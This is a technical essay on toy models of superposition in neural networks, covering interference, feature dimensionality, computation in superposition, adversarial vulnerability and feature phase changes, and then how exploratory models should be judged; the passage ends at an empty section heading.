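Five unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon are each 72 degrees from their neighbours. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72°, or 0.309, and the other pairs have a dot product of cos 144°, or −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its readout is correct. The two features opposite it get −0.809, which the ReLU turns into zero, but its two neighbours each get a false signal of 0.309.

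A bias of −0.309 would remove the false signals, but it would also reduce the readout for feature 1 to 0.691. Longer vectors can make up for this. If every vector has squared length r, feature 1 reads r + b and its neighbours read 0.309r + b. Setting these to 1 and 0 gives r = 1.447 and b = −0.447, so each vector has a length of about 1.2. (Elhage and colleagues give the length as 1/(1 − b), but by their own equations it is the squared length that has to equal 1 − b.)

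This correction is exact only at full activation:

| | Feature 1 | Each neighbour | Each opposite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1, unit vectors, no bias | 1 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Value 1, longer vectors, bias −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 0.5, unit vectors, no bias | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Value 0.5, longer vectors, bias −0.447 | 0.276 | 0 | 0 |

At half activation, the bias still removes the false signals, but the readout for feature 1 is little more than half of what it should be. When feature 1 is below 0.309, its readout is zero. Averaged over all values of feature 1 from 0 to 1, the correction still halves the squared error, from about 0.064 to 0.032. A slightly weaker bias reduces the error further because it restores some of the signal while letting very little interference through. The trained pentagons have slightly negative biases, and their corners do not lie exactly on the unit circle.

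The pentagon can fail badly when two features are active, giving the strongest readout to a feature that is absent. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the feature vectors have length one, and there is no bias. Feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, gets 0.309 from each, so its readout is 0.618. Features 1 and 3 reduce each other's readouts to 0.191.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

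Elhage and colleagues also defined a feature's dimensionality, which measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. For a corner of the pentagon with unit vectors, the sum is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(−0.809)², or 1 + 0.191 + 1.309, which is 2.5. So D is 1/2.5, or 2/5. Lengthening all five vectors equally does not change this. The five features together use exactly two dimensions. (Trained networks tend to settle at a few particular values of D, and 2/5 is one of them.)

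Dimensionality does not measure error, because squaring the overlaps removes their signs. Most of the pentagon's sum comes from the −0.809 overlaps, which are harmless when only one feature is active. The 0.309 overlaps, which do cause errors, contribute only 0.191. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that this quantity describes geometry and does not measure how accurately a network can recover a feature. They also note that Scherlis and colleagues defined the same quantity in 2022 under the name "capacity".

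### Crosstalk before 2022

The algebra of interference is much older than the toy networks. In the early 1970s, researchers studied associative memories that store pairs of vectors, each consisting of a cue c and a response r, in a single table M = Σⱼ rⱼcⱼᵀ. Presenting cue i to the memory gives:

Mcᵢ = (cᵢ·cᵢ)rᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (cⱼ·cᵢ)rⱼ

The result is the correct response plus a share of every other response whose cue overlaps with cue i. Researchers call this second part crosstalk. It has the same form as interference in a toy network and disappears if the cues are at right angles to each other.

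In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used a similar scheme to represent structured information, such as who did what to whom in a sentence. He represented each role (like subject) and each word as a vector, combined each role vector with the vector for its word using the tensor product, and added up the results. Multiplying the total by a role's vector gives back the word in that role, plus some of the other words if the role vectors overlap. Better readout vectors can remove the other words if the role vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more roles than dimensions.

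Compressed sensing has a related measure called coherence, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions. If the directions have length one and at most k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, the crosstalk in any readout is at most k times the coherence. Elhage and colleagues compare coherence directly with interference in a linear network, which is the sum of the squares of the same overlaps.

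Even the idea of removing crosstalk with a nonlinear function predates the toy networks. In a Hopfield network, a type of associative memory from 1982, each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input, so crosstalk does no damage unless it is large enough to change the sign.

### What the toy networks changed

In these older systems, the designer usually chose the vectors or drew them at random, then calculated the crosstalk. In a toy network, training adjusts the directions, so researchers can see which overlaps remain when the network can move its features apart. Some of these overlaps look bad if judged by coherence alone. For example, training produces opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, even though such a pair has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value.

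Elhage and colleagues also varied how often features occur together. Training tended to put correlated features at right angles. When there was not enough room for that, it put them close together, so that each produced a positive signal for the other. If there was still too little room, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together often ended up opposite each other. This pattern makes sense because a false signal for a feature does little harm if that feature is usually present anyway, and two features that never occur together cannot cancel each other out.

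Overlap between correlated features can be useful. Shi and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which such features help reconstruct one another. The usual definition of interference as a false signal does not quite fit this case, because part of the signal is correct.

All of this could have been derived without training a network. One line of algebra shows, for example, that negative interference does not increase the loss. In the published account, however, Elhage and colleagues present the analysis as an explanation of training results that had surprised them. Even if the analysis came first, the arrangements of correlated features seem much harder to predict without running the experiment.

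### Computing in superposition

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues trained another network to compute absolute values, to test whether a network could also compute with overlapping features. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it exactly takes two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons could handle 20 features without interference. They trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features. At high sparsity, it computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

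"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an arrangement called asymmetric superposition, found in a toy network that computes absolute values. In a simplified version, features A and B share one neuron, with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. If only B is active, at −1, the neuron's activation is ½. The output for B is then 1, which is correct, and A gets a false signal of only ¼. If only A is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The output for A is correct, but B gets a false signal of 4. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A is positive, which makes the total for B negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero. The network has thus converted harmful positive interference into nearly harmless negative interference.

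Adler and Shavit have since proved, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Representing that many on/off features takes only on the order of log m′ dimensions, as Shi and colleagues point out, so computing with features in superposition is far more demanding than storing them. To study whether training finds circuits that compute efficiently in superposition, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with a limited number of neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs. For 100 inputs, that would mean 4,950 outputs.

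### A network that probably did not compute in superposition

The phrase "computation in superposition" was soon applied to a case it probably did not fit. Braun and colleagues had trained a small network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of about 0.083 per active feature, but theirs reached about 0.06. The obvious explanation was that the functions were sharing neurons. Braun and colleagues themselves suggested that this "compressed computation" might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

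*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation. Braun and colleagues had embedded the inputs along fixed random directions that were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. A connection that bypassed the neurons carried the resulting overlaps to the output. To produce the correct answers, the neurons had to compute the ReLU functions and also compensate for this mixing of the inputs. Their effective target was:

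yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

M is a table of unintended mixing weights. The researchers varied the size of M and retrained the network. Up to a point, more mixing gave the network a larger advantage over the 50-function solution, and without mixing the advantage vanished. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its error soon rose to at least that of the 50-function solution. The network seems to have done well mainly by reducing the error the mixing introduced.

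So the apparent evidence for computing in superposition probably came from interference in the input directions, though the researchers did not work out everything the trained network was doing. They could test the claim because it had a definite meaning, that a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and because they could remove the mixing and train again. The correction applies only to this setup. Removing the bypass and training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, seems to produce a network that does share its 50 neurons among all 100 functions.

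### Interference and adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues also used interference to explain adversarial examples. Without superposition, the readout for a feature depends only on that feature, so its row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can change the readout by slightly altering many unrelated features.

If we ignore the ReLU, the largest change that an attack of length λ can make to one readout is λ times the length of that feature's row. For unit vectors, the row's length is 1/√D, which is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and about 1.58 for a corner of the pentagon. An attacker can raise some features and lower others, so negative overlaps are as useful to the attacker as positive ones.

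Elhage and colleagues tested the toy networks with adversarial attacks one-tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and attacked them with a more standard, gradient-based method. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip when the features formed opposite pairs, so the number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability. They also found that networks stored fewer features per dimension after adversarial training, which includes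 attacked inputs in the training data.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some other change might make its activations easier to reconstruct. They also had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18 and test whether the network became harder to attack.

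In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked around the lack of a feature list by studying the last layer of a classifier, where each class, such as "truck" or "car", has a known direction. In a small synthetic task, an optimiser found attacks that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

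Stevinson and colleagues then trained classifiers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they used the overlaps to predict its effect on the classes other than the original and the target, then compared this with the actual effect. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten. The two-dimensional classifiers were only 59% accurate, so this is an extreme case, but strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. The experiments tested predictions about interference between classes, and it remains unclear how far the results extend to features in the middle of a network, which nobody has labelled in advance.

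*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a more recent but less convincing explanation of why adversarial training reduces superposition. It proposes that the training removes "non-robust" features, which are useful on clean inputs but easily disrupted. To test this, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. At 90% sparsity, however, the settings allow attacks of length about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature, so the result may have more to do with the chosen feature sizes than with interference.

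Researchers have also applied the concept to language models. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states that interference limits how precisely one can alter a single feature without affecting others, and describes a way to fine-tune language models so that their features are nearly at right angles. This made targeted changes more reliable without reducing performance on the fine-tuning task.

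### Interference between weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, July 2025) extended the concept from features to the connections between them. It treats the original toy network as a simple circuit meant to copy each input to its output. On this reading, WᵀW contains the effective connections between features. Only the connections from a feature to itself belong to the intended circuit, and the rest are side effects of storing the features in too few dimensions. The same should happen between any two layers with features in superposition, so a researcher who found all the features in a language model would still see many connections that serve no purpose.

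The note defines these interference weights in two ways. One definition compares each observed weight with the weight an ideal network without superposition would have, and counts the difference as interference. The other removes a weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. The two can give different results. In the pentagon with longer vectors, each feature's connection to itself is 1.447, while the ideal is 1. The first definition counts the extra 0.447 as interference, but the second counts the whole connection as real because removing it would make the loss much worse.

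To see whether interference weights could be recognised in practice, the researchers trained two toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The real weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in small language models. But in one of those models, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding all the small weights would remove some real ones. Applying either definition to every weight in a large model is also impractical, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

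Olah, Turner and Conerly ask readers to treat these results like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when checking whether a model's aims are safe, but say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". The adversarial results are a good reason to doubt it, since an attacker may be able to exploit connections that have little effect on ordinary inputs.

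### Introduced, made precise or spread?

Interference belongs in the middle category of the three-way test. The toy networks did not introduce it, because associative memories already had the same algebra and compressed sensing already had a way to measure overlaps. The networks were also not the only source of its later extensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly report that they had been concerned about interference weights since before the 2022 paper appeared.

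The 2022 work spread an existing concept, but it also added to it. It related the loss caused by an overlap to the overlap's sign and to the sparsity of the features, and it gave researchers quantities to calculate, such as the number of features per dimension, which Gorton and Lewis used in their own experiments. A good theoretical essay could have supplied part of this. But the treatment of correlated features and of the asymmetric sharing of neurons came from training toy networks and examining what they had learned, so here the networks did contribute to the concept.

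## Did the toy networks supply the concept of a feature phase change?

The toy superposition networks contributed more to the concept of feature phase change than to the other two concepts. Researchers already knew of abrupt transitions in related systems, but before 2022 nobody seems to have mapped when a network does not represent a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it a dimension of its own. The name "phase change" is doubtful, because replications and later studies found that some of these changes are gradual.

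### Three outcomes for a feature

In their first training runs, Elhage and colleagues saw that the network either did not learn a feature, learned it in superposition, or gave it a dedicated dimension. The transitions between these outcomes looked sharp, so the researchers tried to draw a phase diagram, like the one physicists use to show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam.

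In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense is a discontinuity that arises as a system becomes infinitely large. Elhage and colleagues noted that they used the term more loosely, for any discontinuous change, as they had to because some of their networks have only two features. Even a linear network meets this looser definition. With m dimensions, it stores the m most important features, so a feature that becomes more important than the last of these goes from no dimension to a whole one in a single step. The toy networks therefore added the region between "ignored" and "dedicated", where features share dimensions, but not the idea of a sudden switch between the two.

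### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case needs only a little algebra. Take a network with one hidden dimension and no bias, and two features with importances 1 and I. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S (its density), and its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x² over that range is 1/3, so the expected value of x² for each feature is p/3. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of setting the weights:

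- W = [1, 0] stores only the first feature. The readout for the second is always zero, and the expected loss is Ip/3.
- W = [0, 1] stores only the second feature, and the expected loss is p/3.
- W = [1, −1] stores both, pointing in opposite directions. Errors occur only when both are active, which has probability p². If x₁ is the larger value, the readouts are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so both are too small by x₂. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, which makes the expected loss p²(1 + I)/6.

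Dropping a feature adds a loss proportional to p, while sharing adds a loss proportional to p², so sharing gives the lower loss once the features are rare enough. Sharing is better than dropping the second feature when p < 2I/(1 + I), and better than dropping the first when p < 2/(1 + I). Only the first condition matters if the second feature is less important than the first, and only the second condition matters if it is more important.

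With I = 0.1, sharing is best below a density of about 0.18. The expected losses on either side of that threshold are:

| Density | Store only the first | Store only the second | Store both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0167 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.0167 | 0.1667 | 0.0458 |

At the threshold, sharing and dropping the second feature both give a loss of about 0.0061. The lowest possible loss therefore doesn't jump as density rises, but its slope drops abruptly from 2I/3, or 0.067, to I/3, or 0.033. This kink, where one curve crosses another, is what Elhage and colleagues mean by a first-order phase change. The best weights also jump there, from [1, −1] to [1, 0], and the second feature loses its direction.

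The algebra can't show that trained networks jump in this way. The best option from a short fixed list changes abruptly when one option overtakes another, but training can also settle on weights in between, such as [1, −0.5]. The exact threshold also depends on leaving out the bias. A network with biases can output the average value p/2 for a feature it has dropped, which reduces the loss from dropping the second feature to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the opposite pair keeps its zero biases, the threshold for I = 0.1 moves from 0.18 to 0.16.

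### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues checked the diagram by training networks of this size. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They then recorded the length of the second feature's direction and its overlap with the first feature's direction. The trained networks produced the same three regions as the calculation.

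Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance, I, of the third. They considered four arrangements, because a network can form an opposite pair in two ways. It can pair the third feature with one of the others, which gives a loss of p²(1 + I)/6 by the same algebra, or it can pair the other two and give the third its own dimension, which gives a loss of p²/3. The second way has the lower loss whenever I is greater than 1, at any sparsity. A feature can therefore gain its own dimension without the network dropping any other feature. The comparison omitted an arrangement in which all three features share the two dimensions.

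A different experiment gives better evidence of a real jump, because it did not start from a list of arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, which produces a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer. At first the pentagon gradually stretched, as the other four directions moved towards the rarer feature's. When that feature became rare enough, the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. Training often ended in poor solutions, so the researchers fitted each network several times. They used the poor solutions to follow the loss of each shape on both sides of the switch and saw the two curves cross.

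### Plateaus and jumps

In larger networks, the middle region had internal structure. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features stored. As sparsity rose, this ratio stayed near 1, and later near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly.

The dimensionality of individual features clustered at particular fractions too. Each fraction is a number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them:

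| Dimensionality | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | opposite pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

Some plausible fractions, such as 3/5, did not appear. Five features in three dimensions could form a triangular bipyramid (two pyramids joined at a triangular base), averaging 3/5 of a dimension each. But the three features in the triangle have 2/3 each and the two at the tips have 1/2 each, and those were the values that appeared.

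Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition is not a single phase, and loosely compared it to ice, which has many crystal structures. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the structure is often cleaner when more features compete for space and when training is longer, so the plateaus depend partly on how long a network has trained.

Elhage and colleagues also found jumps during training. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of some features jumped from one value to another, and features swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these, but they did not test the idea.

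A jump during training differs from a boundary in the phase diagram. Each point in the diagram represents fully trained networks, and only the data differ between points. During training, the weights change while the statistics of the data stay the same. Either could exist without the other. The training jumps were also less novel, since Elhage and colleagues cite earlier reports of sudden changes during training, including work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

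### What the replications changed

Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly in a comment on the 2022 paper. Elhage and colleagues had considered only three arrangements, but McGrath left out the bias and allowed the two weights to take any values. He found that when the data are fairly dense and both features are important, the best solution can be to point both features in the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2 each, which is not one of those three arrangements. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. McGrath called this a "confused feature" regime.

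With equal importances, this merged arrangement has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. That is lower than the p/3 for dropping either feature and, if the density is above 4/7 (about 0.57), lower than the p²/3 for an opposite pair. In the comparison of three arrangements, the opposite pair had the lowest loss at every density below 1. But if the network can output a dropped feature's average, dropping has the same loss as merging. The merged region may therefore depend a good deal on the missing bias.

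McGrath's other result is more relevant to the name "phase change". Along part of the boundary, the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another as sparsity changes, and he used this to explain a blurry patch in the diagram where the three regions meet. However, the switch between an opposite pair and the merged arrangement appeared discontinuous. He also found that some settings have two separate minima, and that near a transition the better one can be much harder for training to reach. He suggested that if the same holds in larger networks, the jumps during training could be moves between minima.

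In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues at Redwood Research used a different toy model. They trained networks to output a weighted sum of the squares of the features, with too few neurons to compute every square separately. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1 (the same quantity as its dimensionality), and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, giving a little more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions with others would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets no capacity if even its first small increment would reduce the loss by less than that, and a whole dimension if its last increment reduces the loss by more.

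Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit of giving a feature more capacity changes as its capacity grows. If returns diminish, the best allocation spreads capacity across features, but if they increase, it gives whole dimensions to a few features and nothing to the rest. In the Redwood model, returns diminish when the kurtosis of the feature values is above 3. For a feature with density p whose active values are uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so returns diminish when the density is below 0.6. A feature's capacity then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it becomes more important, whereas at higher densities it jumps from 0 to 1 when the feature's importance passes that of the others.

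In this model, features enter and leave superposition gradually, and the abrupt change happens only where there is no superposition. Scherlis and colleagues compare the diagram to that of a physical system with a critical point, beyond which a sudden transition becomes a smooth one, though they say the resemblance is imperfect.

They also trained both kinds of toy network with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activation functions (GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU). The Redwood networks' diagrams had the same general shape with all three. The Anthropic network's diagrams varied more and had a large region where a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, probably because of opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the Anthropic network kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. So the diagram depends on both the activation function,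 which Sachan had singled out in his earlier comment, and what the network has to compute.

Changing the architecture can remove the phase boundaries. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeats the experiment with toy networks divided into several smaller ones, called experts, each of which handles some of the inputs. The undivided network showed discrete phase changes as sparsity and importance varied, but these changes disappeared as the number of experts increased.

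### Sample size and training time

The 2022 paper described both finished networks and training in terms of phases. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) distinguished the jumps during training from transitions that depend on the number of training samples. They mainly studied six features in two dimensions, in the limit where exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that regular polygons, with any leftover features dropped, are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero and training can linger nearby.

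Their Bayesian analysis does not follow a single training run. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the samples seen so far. Each polygon then has a score, and a lower score means a higher probability:

score ≈ nL + λ log n + constant

Here n is the number of samples, L is the loss, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that reflects how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, but a higher λ, 8.5, because it fixes three more numbers (two coordinates and a bias for the sixth feature), each of which adds one half to λ. The simpler pentagon is more probable when n is small, and the hexagon becomes more probable as n grows. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues tested this by drawing weights at random according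 to their probabilities, using ten datasets for each sample size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 samples.

They then trained networks in the ordinary way on 1,000 samples. The loss levelled off near the values for particular polygons and then dropped, and the estimated complexity rose as the loss fell. The researchers started some runs close to a high-loss square to make transitions easier to observe. They started another 400 from weights drawn from the Bayesian probabilities for only 100 samples, and the losses in those runs also levelled off at the values for known critical points.

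The clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in these training runs. Chen and colleagues accept that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. They propose the weaker claim that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. Their work gives "phase transition" an exact meaning in the toy network, but it varies the number of samples, which is on neither axis of the 2022 diagram.

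### Older phase transitions in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing had a phase diagram long before the toy networks. The problem is to recover a list of n numbers, only k of them nonzero, from m fixed mixtures of the numbers. Between 2005 and 2009, David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out for which values of n, k and m a standard recovery method almost always succeeds and for which it almost always fails. For very long lists, the boundary between success and failure is sharp, and the m required is roughly proportional to k log(n/k).

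Elhage and colleagues pointed out this parallel and called it "suspicious", but could not say how the two kinds of transition were connected. Compressed sensing is about recovering a whole list, while the toy diagram shows what happens to one feature. The mixtures in compressed sensing are also given in advance, and the question is whether the list can be recovered from them. In a toy network, training sets the directions, and the result shows whether storing a feature is worth the interference.

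The large-scale study by Guo and colleagues has since connected feature phase changes much more closely to compressed sensing. They studied phase transitions in the technical sense that Elhage and colleagues had set aside, in which a sharp transition requires a very large system. They found that the width at which a network begins to store every feature grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. This is the compressed-sensing expression with E in place of k. For 10,000 features with an average of 50 active, the expression equals about 265, and the width is that number multiplied by a constant that depends on how the feature values are spread.

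Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, but the interference from storing it shrinks as the network gets wider. The critical width is where the two sources of loss become comparable. The two-feature case has the same tradeoff, except that sparsity varies instead of width.

The transition they found is continuous, since the share of features the network stores rises steadily with width until it reaches 100%. Below the critical width, though, each feature is either stored or almost entirely left out, so the network as a whole can change gradually even when the outcome for each feature is all-or-nothing.

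Superposition is present on both sides of this transition. Guo and colleagues show that a network with many equally important, independent and rare features always does better with at least one opposite pair than with none, because storing one more feature helps in proportion to its density and hurts in proportion to the density squared. The boundary between no superposition and some superposition, prominent in the 2022 diagram, therefore does not occur for such data.

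### Abrupt changes in language models

No published study appears to have shown that a trained language model abruptly switches how it stores a feature as that feature becomes rarer or less important. Such a study could be easy to miss, because researchers use "phase change" and similar terms for so many things. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for example, defines a phase transition as "any abrupt change in a target behavior or metric of interest".

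Most of the reported phase changes occur during training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses the term for the rapid emergence, fairly early in training, of specialised attention patterns such as those of induction heads. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a change in the words a small model produces. The average length of its correctly formed words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". Neither result shows how the models stored any feature.

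The closest analogue is in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which examines models trained on a mixture of web text and a smaller dataset dense with facts. A model has to divide its limited capacity between the two. Learning the facts reduces the overall loss only when the model is large enough or the factual data make up a large enough share of the mixture, and the best division can change discontinuously at that point. This closely resembles the reasoning behind the toy diagram, since in both, frequency and capacity determine what is worth storing. But it applies to a whole body of facts and doesn't establish whether the model stores them in overlapping directions.

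Guo and colleagues cite a more direct connection. In 2026, Sarkar and Deka distilled a language model by training narrower models to imitate it. Below a critical width, the narrow models' loss did not fall past a certain floor, and that critical width varied with E log(n/E), as the toy theory predicts. Sarkar and Deka attribute the floor to features that the narrow models discarded. This is encouraging for the theory, but a floor in the overall loss is only indirect evidence about individual features, and the experiment varied width. Guo and colleagues suggest that later work could use sparse autoencoders to test more of their predictions in language models.

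A direct test would require training a series of otherwise similar models on data in which one feature occurs more or less often, then measuring that feature's direction in each model. This seems feasible with a small language model and an artificial topic. The hard part would be establishing that the researchers had found the same feature in every model.

### How much of the concept was new?

The toy work came closer to introducing feature phase change than to introducing either of the other two concepts. Earlier work had found sharp boundaries in compressed sensing and sudden swaps between stored and dropped features in linear networks, and interpretability researchers had seen sudden changes during training. None of these findings shows what happens to a single feature as a function of its sparsity and relative importance, with superposition as one possible outcome. Later researchers also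 built on the toy work's phase diagram. McGrath corrected part of it, Scherlis and colleagues derived its counterpart for another task, and the mixture-of-experts study tested whether its boundaries held in a different architecture.

The diagram's three regions could have been found without training any networks, since the two-feature case can be worked out in half a page of algebra. It is much less plausible that algebra alone would have revealed the plateaus or the stretching and collapse of the pentagon, which Elhage and colleagues found by training networks. Training was also the only way to learn whether networks reach the arrangements that are best according to the algebra.

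The later work supports the three outcomes and the competition between storing and dropping features better than it supports abruptness, the property that gave the concept its name. In the original network, the switch is sudden between some arrangements and smooth between others. It is gradual in the Redwood model's superposition region and absent in toy networks with many experts. Researchers looking for it in a language model should therefore measure how sharp the change is rather than assume it is abrupt, and a gradual change would not by itself count against the rest of the diagram.

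## How should exploratory success be judged?

An exploratory model succeeds if it gives researchers concepts, methods or questions that stay useful under different assumptions or in other systems. The toy superposition networks meet this standard fairly well, but the large number of papers that build on them is weaker evidence of success than it looks.

### Can an exploratory model fail?

Calling a model exploratory can seem to protect it from ever failing. If a toy network's prediction is false of a language model, a defender can answer that nobody meant the network to predict anything. If nobody finds a use for the network, they can answer that exploration takes time, and that biologists took four decades to find a fish that fit Turing's model.

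Psychologists have argued about a similar excuse. In 2012, Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed that researchers separate confirmatory from exploratory data analysis. Testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it produces invalid statistics, but the proposal allows this as long as the researcher labels the analysis exploratory. Feest and Devezer object that relabeling a misused test doesn't make it a reliable way to discover things, and that the proposal lets researchers report only the patterns they like. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or supplies. They prefer the older approach of the statistician John Tukey, who expected exploratory analysts to describe the ordinary and negative patterns in the data along with the surprising ones.

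Gelfert also argues that exploration is open to criticism. He says that standards of fruitfulness vary between fields, but that researchers can often agree on whether a particular exploratory move has been fruitful. The worry that exploration is immune to criticism is therefore a reason to state the standards in advance, including what would count as failing to meet them.

### Standards and how to fall short of them

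Gelfert's own standards are adequacy and fruitfulness. An exploratory move is adequate if it suits the task, so varying settings that have no bearing on the puzzle is inadequate. A move is fruitful if it leads researchers to something they can use, such as a better model or a target they had not considered. Fruitfulness can be judged only in hindsight, and Turing's model, which passes this test today, would have failed it in 1980.

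To judge a model at an earlier stage, Gelfert draws on the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who wrote about the "generative potential" of scientific work and about heuristic appraisal, the judgement of whether a line of research deserves more effort. A model can fail this test without containing any mistakes, because researchers may have better things to work on. In 2022 the toy networks were worth pursuing, since they took very little compute to train and superposition was a serious obstacle to interpretability. That was a good reason to start the work, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded.

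Feest and Devezer judge exploratory research more by how it is done than by what it finds. A good explorer varies the parameters systematically and makes assumptions explicit, so that others can ask what justifies them. Someone who reports only the favourable settings fails this test, even if the result later proves important. Elhage and colleagues did well by this standard. They stated their assumptions, varied sparsity and importance over wide ranges, and reported weaknesses in their own experiments. However, McGrath found an arrangement missing from their phase diagram.

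Concepts need a standard of their own, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap supplied one in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to do its job, and it should be exact, simple and fruitful. By fruitful he meant that scientists can use it to state many general laws or theorems. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, an animal that lives in water, with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the animals it covers have much more in common. An explication can fail because the new concept is exact but useless, or because it differs so much from the old one that it is about something else.

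The 2022 definition of superposition does well on Carnap's standard in the toy networks, where it is exact and researchers have used it to state general results, such as how the width needed to store every feature grows with the number of features. It is less exact in a language model, because nobody has defined "feature" well enough to count the features there.

### Lessons from simulated scientists

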